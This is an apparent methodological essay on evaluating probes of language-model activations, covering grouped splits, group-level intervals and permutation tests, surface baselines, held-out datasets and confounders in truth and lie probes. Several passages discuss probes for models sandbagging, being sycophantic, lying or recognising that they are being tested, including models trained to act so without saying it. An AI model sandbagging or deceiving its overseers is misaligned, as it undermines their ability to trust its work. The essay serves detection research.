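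Comparing activations exactly can miss duplicates, because running the same text in a different batch can change the last digits of its activation. Comparing the texts as well, ignoring case and spacing, helps catch these. Finding near-duplicates requires a threshold, such as a high cosine similarity between activations after subtracting their mean. A loose threshold can chain many moderately similar rows into a giant group, so the size of the largest group is worth checking.

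The merging step then uses the duplicate identifier as another key. This matters if examples that share a question or person must also stay together, because splitting by question alone can put duplicates in both train and test, and splitting by duplicate cluster alone can do the same to examples that share a question.

### Intervals that count groups

A grouped split removes leakage between the training and test sets, but the test rows still come in groups. The usual standard error treats them as independent and is therefore too small. If each group has m test rows, and ρ is the correlation between the probe being right on one row and right on another row of the same group, the standard error grows by a factor of

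√(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Suppose a probe has an accuracy of 0.80 on 1,000 test rows in 100 groups of ten. The usual formula gives a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 0.013. With ρ = 0.3, the factor is 1.92 and the standard error is 0.024.

The experimenter can resample whole groups to get an interval for the score without estimating ρ. For a test set of 100 groups, this means drawing 100 groups at random with replacement, keeping all the rows of each, and computing the score. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores gives the interval. This treats the trained probe as fixed. To include variation from training, the experimenter has to retrain the probe on each resampled dataset. Some groups will then appear more than once, and all copies of a group must stay in the same fold so that duplicates don't end up on both sides of the split.

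Rupa and Andy (2026) show in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* how much the unit of resampling can matter. They tested whether a model's activations show that it has memorised a text. They trained a probe to separate memorised texts from paraphrases the model had not memorised, then used it to classify a text left out of the probe's training. Each text and each paraphrase appeared 24 times, with different neutral openings.

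To allow for differences unrelated to memorisation, Rupa and Andy subtracted the accuracy of a similar probe that separated two sets of paraphrases. In GPT-2 Medium, the remaining gap was 0.195, with a 95% interval of 0.184 to 0.203 from resampling the openings. When they instead left out whole texts, one of seven at a time, the gap ranged from 0.095 to 0.250. This range is not a confidence interval, but it is more relevant to a claim about new texts, because adding openings from the same seven texts would not increase the number of texts tested.

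### Permuting labels by group

A permutation test estimates how high a probe would score if the labels were unrelated to the activations. The experimenter shuffles the labels, repeats the whole procedure, and compares the real score with the scores from shuffled labels. If k of B shuffles give a score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1).

If all the rows in a group have the same label, the shuffle should move labels between groups, not between individual rows. Shuffling by row gives rows in the same group different labels, so the probe can no longer score well by recognising the group. In the earlier example with 400 groups, 4,096 dimensions and no concept in the activations, recognising known groups gives an accuracy of 0.999 under a row split. Shuffling by row would give about 0.5, making the real score look highly significant. Shuffling by group would again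 give about 0.999, which would reveal the leak.

With a grouped split, both shuffles give an average accuracy of about 0.5, but shuffling by group gives a wider spread. Suppose the test set has 80 groups of three rows, and the probe gives all three rows in a group the same prediction. The standard deviation of the shuffled accuracies is about 0.5/√240 = 0.032 when shuffling by row and 0.5/√80 = 0.056 when shuffling by group. A real accuracy of 0.58 would then have a p-value of about 0.007 with row shuffling and 0.08 with group shuffling.

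When labels vary within groups, the experimenter can move each group's whole set of labels to another group of the same size. For pairs with opposite labels, flipping a coin for each pair and swapping its labels on heads is enough.

The random controls in *Learning to Read Out* show the problem with shuffling by row. The paper compares each category with random sets of similar tokens and with labels shuffled among similar tokens. Both controls treat tokens individually, so "dog" can be positive while "Dog" is negative. By step 512, 33 of the 35 categories exceeded the 95th percentile of both controls, but this doesn't rule out that the probe recognised words rather than categories. The grouped split is better evidence on that point, although the paper did not rerun the controls with it. It used only 20 shuffles for each control, so no p-value could be lower than 1/21, or about 0.048.

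The shuffled runs also have to repeat any search over layers. To check what remains of a memorised text in Pythia-70M, Rupa and Andy took the highest accuracy over five layers. They also reversed the predictions whenever accuracy was below 0.5, because a probe that is always wrong still separates the classes. The 95th percentile of accuracy over 200 permutations was 0.929, so an accuracy of 0.90 would not have been significant.

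A rough calculation shows how a threshold can be so high. One of the pools has seven texts, each with 24 memorised and 24 control versions, for a total of 336 test rows. If these rows and the five layers were all independent, the 95th percentile would be about 0.57. If the 24 versions in each set always got the same prediction, there would be only 14 independent units, and the percentile would be 12/14, or 0.86. If each text and its control were also right or wrong together, only seven independent units would remain, and the percentile would be 1. The observed threshold of 0.929 lies between the last two cases.

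This may affect one of the paper's findings. The probe still scored 0.922 on a model trained to imitate one that had never memorised the text. Rupa and Andy take this as a sign that the text remained encoded. If the score comes from the same model and the same search over layers, it falls just short of the threshold.

### Experiments in which grouping changed little

Several experiments found almost no difference between the two splits. For the error-detecting probes in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, described earlier, the difference was at most 0.003 AUROC. According to the paper's text, three of the five models did slightly better with the grouped split, but its table shows four. These differences are no larger than the standard deviations across folds, which were 0.003 to 0.006.

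Leakage is unlikely to have raised the scores much. Every problem has a version without errors and at least one with an error, so recognising the problem doesn't reveal the label. The scores were also at least 0.99, which leaves little room for leakage to raise them.

The same applies to Zolfaghari's main experiment, in which a question typically has one correct answer and one wrong one. Keeping the activations for a question together lowered AUROC by at most 0.019, and by less than 0.007 for most models. However, the same kind of probe scored only 0.52 to 0.59 on reworded questions, so a small effect of grouping is no guarantee that a probe works on new wording. (The models in the rewording test may have had different fine-tuning settings, which makes the size of the drop less certain.)

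In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) planted an error in a model's written reasoning and let the model continue. Their probes predicted whether the model would ignore the error, correct it or carry it through to a wrong answer. Leakage seemed more likely here because the same question appears with several planted errors, and a hard question may tend to produce the same outcome each time. Yet keeping all continuations of a question in one fold changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on every task.

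This may be because Jia and Mu compressed 10,752 numbers per row into 128 before training, which makes individual questions harder to recognise. Their whole dataset has about 2.8 continuations per question, so the 2,000 rows in this check may cover around 700 questions. With 128 inputs and 700 questions, the formula for the difference-of-means probe, Φ(√(d/G)), gives an accuracy of about 0.67 for recognising groups, even in the extreme case where all of a question's rows share one of two labels. A neural network could do better, but a question's rows share a label less consistently in real data, so a small leak is plausible.

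Correcting the labels mattered much more in this study. The three-way probe was 99.9% accurate with labels from a keyword rule, because those labels largely followed the type of planted error. Accuracy fell to 75.0% when the labels came from a language model that judged each continuation.

The grouped split is still worth using despite these results, since it takes little work and a small difference between grouped and ungrouped scores is informative. The results suggest that the difference will be large in data where labels agree within groups, the activations identify the group, and the concept itself is not already easy to read.

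### Whether to keep people together in every case

Medical researchers have debated the same choice under other names. Subject-wise cross-validation keeps all of a person's records on the same side of the split, while record-wise cross-validation assigns each record separately, according to the tutorial *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation*. In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) argue that validation data should relate to the training data in the same way as data from the patients a clinic will see.

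In a reply, Little, in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies*, divides their case for the subject-wise method into three claims:

- It mimics clinical use, where every patient is new.
- It correctly estimates the error on new patients.
- The record-wise method underestimates that error, because the same people appear in training and testing.

Little's objection is that the subject-wise method leaves an important problem unsolved. He also writes that he had trouble understanding the paper's assumptions when he reviewed it.

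The first claim depends on the application, since a phone app, for example, may follow the same users for months. For a probe that will meet both known and new people, neither split alone gives the right number. If a share s of future rows comes from known people, the expected accuracy is

s × (accuracy on known people) + (1 − s) × (accuracy on new people).

With accuracies of 0.90 and 0.77 and s = 0.3, this is 0.81.

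A subject-wise score estimates the error on new patients only if they resemble the people in the dataset. If the dataset has few people, holding out a fold removes much of the variety from the training data, so the score may be lower than that of a final model trained on everyone. With ten people and five folds, for instance, each model trains on eight people.

The third claim usually holds for a diagnosis, which tends to be the same in all of a person's records. It can fail for measurements taken before and after treatment, which have opposite labels.

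If a classifier has learned to recognise individual patients, a subject-wise test will reveal its poor performance on new ones but won't improve it. Improving it takes more people, a stronger penalty, or inputs that identify people less clearly. For a probe meant for new people, I think Saeb and colleagues are right to recommend the subject-wise score, as long as the interval around it reflects the number of people, not the number of records.

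## Holding out whole datasets, and cues that grouping leaves in place

A grouped split stops a probe from scoring well by recognising a person, word or question from its training data, but it doesn't remove a cue that runs through the whole dataset. If false answers are usually longer than true ones, they are usually longer in every fold, so a probe that has learned only "long means false" will also do well on new questions.

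In HaluEval QA, a benchmark that pairs correct answers with made-up ones, the correct answers average 2.3 words and the made-up ones 11.2, so answer length is a cue to the label.

### Surface baselines

A surface baseline is a classifier that uses only the text or simple features of it, not the activations. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) used one in *Judging by the Cover* to audit 14 benchmarks and a cleaned version of one of them. Their baseline is a logistic regression on six features of the answer alone: the number of negations, whether the answer starts with one, the rate of hedging words, the number of words, the average word length and the share of distinct words. Both answers to a question stay in the same fold.

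| Dataset | AUROC of the six-feature baseline |
|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | 0.973 |
| MedHallu (medical answers) | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI (logical entailment) | 0.641 |
| TruthfulQA, cleaned | 0.528 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.525 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 0.509 |

Both length and negation can serve as cues. On MedHallu, word count alone reaches an AUROC of 0.710. On TruthfulQA, negation matters most, and dropping the negation features lowers the AUROC to 0.592. Namjoo and colleagues point out that a negative answer is often the appropriate reply to a misconception, so negation there partly reflects meaning. A probe that relied on negation would still fail wherever the true answer is a plain affirmative.

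To clean TruthfulQA, they scored each pair of answers by how strongly the differences between the two answers reinforced the cues the baseline uses. They removed the pair that reinforced them most, refitted the baseline, and repeated this until its AUROC was at most 0.53. They then restored any pairs that didn't push it back above that limit, which left 476 of the 790 pairs. Because the pairs were selected to defeat this particular baseline, a baseline with other features might still find cues in the remaining pairs.

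Cues can be just as strong in data for other concepts. Evaluation-awareness probes are meant to detect whether a model treats a prompt as a test. Researchers often score them on 400 prompts from the SAD dataset, where the test prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the others are real user requests. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) trained a bag-of-words classifier on these prompts, based only on which words each prompt contains. It reached an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.595 for length alone and 0.515 for shuffled labels. Words such as "choices" pointed to a test, and words such as "write" and "message" to a real request.

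Noël kept prompts with the same text in the same fold. Without this grouping, the AUROC was 0.994. Grouping could have made little difference, because only 5 of the 400 prompts repeat an earlier one, while the difference in format affects nearly all of them.

The same prompts can also influence which probe researchers choose. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained 480 probes, using six training sets at each of 80 layers, and for each training set kept the probe that scored best on these prompts. This may have favoured layers that encode the format of a prompt over layers that encode anything about being tested.

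### What a surface baseline refutes

A high baseline means that wording alone could produce the probe's score, so the score does not prove that the probe detects anything deeper. The baseline does not show that the probe relies on wording, or that the model does not represent the concept. A model could encode both the multiple-choice format and the fact that it is being tested, and results on these prompts could not separate the two.

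The baseline's score is also not directly comparable with the probe's if the two were trained on different data. Noël's bag-of-words classifier was trained on labelled prompts from the set used for scoring, while the evaluation-awareness directions came from separate contrasting prompts, so the classifier had an advantage.

Noël therefore added a control probe, built the same way but with its meaning removed. Each direction in a set published by Manek is an average of differences between two versions of a question. Noël flipped the sign of each difference at random, so that the average no longer pointed from one version to the other. The published score is the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5, above or below, at any layer. In eight comparisons, covering four models and two prompt formats, the meaningless directions reached 70% to 116% of the published value. Searching over layers and counting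 a reversed direction as a success both raise these directions' scores.

A low baseline is weak evidence too, because it rules out only the features it contains. The 0.525 on BoolQ means six features of the answer predict the label poorly, but a bag of words might do better.

A more direct test is to remove the suspected cue and score the probe again. For length, an experimenter can compute the AUROC only over pairs of one positive and one negative row with about the same number of words. A probe that reads only length would then score about 0.5. This test works only if the classes overlap in length, and HaluEval QA may have few matched pairs.

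*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* removes cues in this way for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), sycophancy and bias. It filters out tokens that give the behaviour away, such as system prompts or written reasoning, which lowers AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. On models trained to show a behaviour without mentioning it, the probes scored 0.51 for sandbagging and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.89 and 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluations. The models differ as well as the text, so the missing words may not explain the whole gap.

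It's sometimes fine for a probe to rely on text. If a model writes that it intends to fail a test, a monitor should detect that. But a simpler monitor that reads the text could detect it too, so the case for a probe is strongest when the text doesn't reveal the intention.

### Holding out items, templates, topics and datasets

The other way to expose a cue is to test on data that lack it. How much this reveals depends on what the experimenter holds out.

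| Held out | What training and test still share | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Items, such as cities | template, topic, source | works for more items of the same kind |
| A template | topic, source, choice of labels | works for new wording |
| A topic, such as maths | way of building and labelling examples | works for new subject matter |
| A whole dataset | only what the datasets happen to have in common | works for data that someone else collected |

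Noël's experiments show that testing on new items reveals little about new wording. He wrote six ways of presenting a task as an evaluation and six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, then built a difference-of-means direction from each of the 36 combinations, using the same tasks each time. Two directions built from the same combination but different halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different combinations had an average cosine of 0.37.

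The choice of wording also determined whether larger models appeared more aware of being tested. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between score and model size was positive for 21 combinations and negative for 15, and ranged from −0.99 to 0.94. Four models is a small sample for a correlation, but the slopes were similar when Noël recomputed them on separate halves of the scoring prompts.

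*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* uses sycophancy data from five domains and holds out one of them, maths, for testing, with statements such as "I believe 18 - 12 = 5". The maths examples were otherwise built and labelled in the same way as the training examples. If candid replies in all five domains tended to open with a correction, a probe could still rely on that cue in the maths test.

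*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* often trains a probe on one grammatical phenomenon, such as where "any" and "ever" may occur, and tests it on another, such as verb agreement. The paper compares the probe's accuracy with that of probes trained on shuffled labels. This shows what accuracy to expect by chance, but it can't reveal whether the probe relies on some other cue that separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in both datasets.

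Kunz and Kuhlmann made an early case for such tests in *Test Harder than You Train* (2021). They tested probes for parts of speech and syntactic relations on examples chosen to be harder than the training examples, to find out whether the probes decode linguistic knowledge or learn the task from shallow features.

Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation applies the idea to whole datasets. *Latent Undertow* (2026) takes its version from Fomin (2026) and applies it to 29 datasets with 168,440 examples in total:

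1. Set one dataset aside.
2. Train the probe on the other 28 together.
3. Score it on the dataset set aside, with the threshold fixed at a probability of 0.5.
4. Repeat until each dataset has been the test set once.

Tuning the threshold on each new dataset would give the probe help that it may not have in use.

*Latent Undertow* averages AUROC over only the seven of its 29 datasets that it calls mixed, presumably because each of the other 22 contains a single label, which leaves AUROC undefined. In such a collection, identifying the dataset is nearly enough to determine the label. An ordinary grouped split lets a probe score well this way, because each dataset has groups in both the training and test sets.

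Holding out a dataset works only if the other datasets don't contain the same examples under another name. HaluBench takes 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples word for word from HaluEval QA. On those examples, Namjoo and colleagues' six features reach an AUROC of 0.971. If a probe were trained on HaluEval QA and tested on HaluBench, these examples and their cue would appear in both the training and test data. The duplicate search and the grouping of inner folds described earlier therefore apply to whole datasets too.

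### Truth probes within and across domains

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how far truth probes transfer in Llama-3.3-70B. They wrote or adapted true and false statements of five types: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They also built two datasets about lying.

- In the sycophancy data, a user who claims expertise suggests an answer to a multiple-choice question. In a lie, the model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. In the honest control, the user suggests the answer that the model had already given. The model agrees with the user in both, so agreement gives nothing away.
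- In the expectation-inverted data, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest. A true statement then violates the user's expectation, and the dataset counts it as a lie.

The probe is logistic regression on the average activation of the answer's tokens at layer 33. These are its approximate AUROCs.

| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one domain | new examples from that domain | above 0.95 |
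| Definitional | empirical | 0.99 |
| The five truth types | the two lying datasets | 0.55 |
| Sycophancy | definitional | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted | the five truth types | 0.28 |
| All domains together | each domain | close to the best single-domain probe |

The expectation-inverted labels reverse factual truth, so a probe that picks up factual truth from them learns it backwards, which helps explain the 0.28.

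The high transfer scores between the five truth types are probably a little optimistic, because Ying and colleagues chose the layer, probe family and penalty by their average score on those same transfers. The poor results on lying do not have this bias, but they do depend on the model. Probes trained on four of the truth types detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the versions trained to be assistants.

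Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) were more pessimistic in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They used probes to predict whether a model's own answer is correct, on seven datasets covering general questions, reading comprehension, biology and maths. In Qwen 2.5 7B, probes transferred fairly well between similar sets of trivia questions but poorly between most other pairs. The cosine between two probes' directions was usually below 0.5.

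They also trained probes on several tasks at once. Training on every task except the target gave much lower scores than training on the target itself. Probes trained on all seven tasks, including the target, scored close to the task-specific probes. Adding up the seven separate weight vectors worked about as well.

The two studies' results agree more than their titles suggest. In both, a probe trained on all the domains did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence of a general truth direction that single-domain probes fail to find, while Azizian and colleagues attribute it to several separate directions that don't interfere when added together.

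### Why failed transfer leaves both explanations open

A small invented example shows why these results can't distinguish between the two readings. Suppose activations have three coordinates. A true statement shifts them by the amount listed below, and a false one shifts them by the same amount in the opposite direction.

- With a shared direction, the shifts are (1, 2, 0) in domain A, (1, −2, 0) in B and (1, 0, 2) in C. The first coordinate always follows truth.
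- With separate directions, they are (1, 0, 0) in A, (0, 1, 0) in B and (0, 0, 1) in C. No coordinate follows truth in more than one domain.

The next table shows the score a difference-of-means probe gives a true statement, with the weights halved for simplicity. False statements get the same score with the opposite sign, so the probe works if the table's score is positive.

| Training data | Test data | Shared direction | Separate directions |
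|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | −3 | 0 |
| A and B | A | 1 | 0.5 |
| A and B | B | 1 | 0.5 |
| A and B | C | 1 | 0 |

Transfer from A to B fails in both cases, even though the shared direction exists in one of them. The probe trained on A gives more weight to the second coordinate, which works in A but leads to wrong predictions in B. Training on both domains cancels the weight on that coordinate.

Joint training also succeeds in both cases, so it doesn't prove that a shared direction exists in any interesting sense. With thousands of dimensions and a handful of domains, a jointly trained probe can easily find a sum of unrelated directions. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be combinations of domain-specific ones, since steering a smaller model along a general direction made its answers slightly worse, while steering along most of the domain-specific directions improved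 them slightly.

Only domain C separates the two cases. Azizian and colleagues also tested probes on a task left out of training, and the poor results favour separate directions for their tasks. But six training tasks may be too few, because in real data the domain-specific parts won't cancel exactly as they do here, and averaging out unrelated ones takes many domains. Ying and colleagues cite a study by Liu and colleagues (2024) in which probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% accuracy on new data, while probes trained on more than 40 transferred robustly.

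The low cosines are weaker evidence than the low scores. An ordinary cosine ignores how unevenly activations spread over their dimensions. Ying and colleagues instead use the Mahalanobis cosine,

w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B),

where Σ is the covariance of the test activations. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores, so the whole expression is simply the correlation between those scores on the test data.

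For example, let the first coordinate have a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, with no correlation between them. Probes with directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) then have scores with a correlation of (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83, so they rank most rows similarly, even though the ordinary cosine between the directions is −0.8, which suggests they are nearly opposite.

Across pairs of domains, the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, and the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The Mahalanobis cosine is useful for understanding a failure, but it can't replace the transfer test, because finding the test domain's direction requires labelled data from that domain.

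### Five probe families on nine collections of essays

If a probe fails to transfer because it found the wrong direction, another probe family might find a better one. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) compared five families in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*. Their probes use the activations of seven text-embedding models to predict a language learner's proficiency, from A1 (beginner) to C (advanced). The data are 6,049 essays from nine collections in seven languages.

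The score is quadratic weighted kappa, which compares the squared errors with those expected if the predictions were unrelated to the labels. It is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect predictions. The table averages the paper's results over models and layers. The surface baseline uses boosted decision trees with only essay length, sentence length and word length as inputs.

| Probe | Test essays from the training collections | Whole collection held out |
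|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Ordinal regression | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Logistic regression | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Neural network, regression | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Neural network, classification | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Surface baseline | 0.45 | 0.34 |

Every family lost more than 0.2, while the best and worst of them differed by only about 0.04 on held-out collections. The choice of probe mattered far less than the choice of test. The probes' lead over three measures of length almost disappeared. (The paper's text gives an average of 0.379 for held-out collections, but its table averages about 0.36, which would put the lead at roughly 0.02.)

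Part of the drop comes from losing the ability to guess an essay's level from its collection. The Italian essays, for instance, are nearly all A2 or B1, and one set of English essays is mostly B2 or C. A classifier that recognised only the collection, and always predicted its average level rounded to the nearest step, would score about 0.23 in the mixed test. Giving every essay the same level within a single held-out collection scores 0.

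Holding out a whole collection can change the language, essay topics, type of exam and raters all at once. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that probing isn't a reliable way to find a language-general measure of proficiency. That seems right for these probes and this amount of data, but the study can't show which change caused the failure. As with truth, it also can't show that no general direction exists. With the Gemini probes, too, broad generalisation depended on diverse training data as well as on architecture.

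A different probe can help if it corrects a specific mistake. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added statements about invented cities, drugs and words, which a model has no basis for classifying as true or false. Across 16 models, standard true/false probes often classified these statements confidently as true or false, and did poorly on datasets they had not trained on. A probe that had a third class for such statements and used evidence from every token transferred better. A simpler three-class probe on the last token transferred less well, so the extra class can't be the only reason.

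### Making truth and its usual companions disagree

No split can separate two concepts that always occur together in the data. If the true statements in a dataset are exactly the ones the user asked for, a probe for truth and a probe for obedience get the same score in every fold. The experimenter needs examples in which only one of the two concepts is present.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built three test sets of this kind, each of which sets truth against one possible confounder.

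- Likelihood: the prompt contains questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, so the model finds the false answer more probable than the true one.
- Persona belief: the model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but the prompt doesn't tell it to say so.
- Compliance: the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. The correct answer comes in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets.

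They also collected answers from models playing 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and honest answers to the same questions from the ordinary assistant. In the plain version, the system prompt reveals the label, because only the false answers follow a character's prompt. In the shared-prompt version, both answers follow the character's prompt.

The table gives the AUROC of five linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B. They differ mainly in their training data.

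| Training data | Characters, own prompts | Characters, shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and negated facts | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies in the same context | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
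| Plain and negated facts plus forced-opposite questions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With their own prompts, the first four probes score about equally well. With a shared prompt, two score almost the same as before and the other two fall below chance. All four score far below chance on the compliance test, so they rank the wrong but compliant answer as more truthful.

The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. In its forced-opposite questions, the system prompt instructs the model to give the factually wrong answer, but the labels still follow the facts. The true answer to these questions is therefore both noncompliant and less likely.

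A short calculation shows why such rows help. Suppose truth moves an activation a distance a along one direction, and compliance moves it a distance b along another at right angles to it. If truth and compliance agree in a share r of the training rows of each class, half the difference between the class means is

a·(truth direction) + (2r − 1)·b·(compliance direction).

On test rows where truth and compliance disagree, a true statement scores a² − (2r − 1)b², where a and b are the sizes of the effects of truth and compliance, and r is the fraction of training rows where the two agree. If they agree in every training row, r = 1 and the probe labels these test rows backwards whenever compliance has the larger effect. If they agree in half of the training rows, the compliance term is zero.

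The new probe is trained on three equally weighted formats. Truth presumably coincides with compliance in two of them, so r is about 2/3, and a difference-of-means probe would keep a third of the compliance term. Von Klinski and colleagues used logistic regression, which can remove more of that term because relying on compliance would misclassify a third of the training rows.

The perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are unsurprising, since the training data were designed to separate truth from likelihood and compliance. The results with the 15 characters are better evidence, although truth also conflicts with likelihood and compliance in the shared-prompt version. The new probe's average AUROC over the characters was at least 0.90 on Llama and two Gemma models.

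Passing all three tests doesn't guarantee that a probe reads the intended concept. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe that reads replies to "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on likelihood, persona belief and compliance, but scored only 0.171 on the characters with a shared prompt. Some other concept must be confounding it, and von Klinski and colleagues expect that their own probe also has undiscovered confounders.
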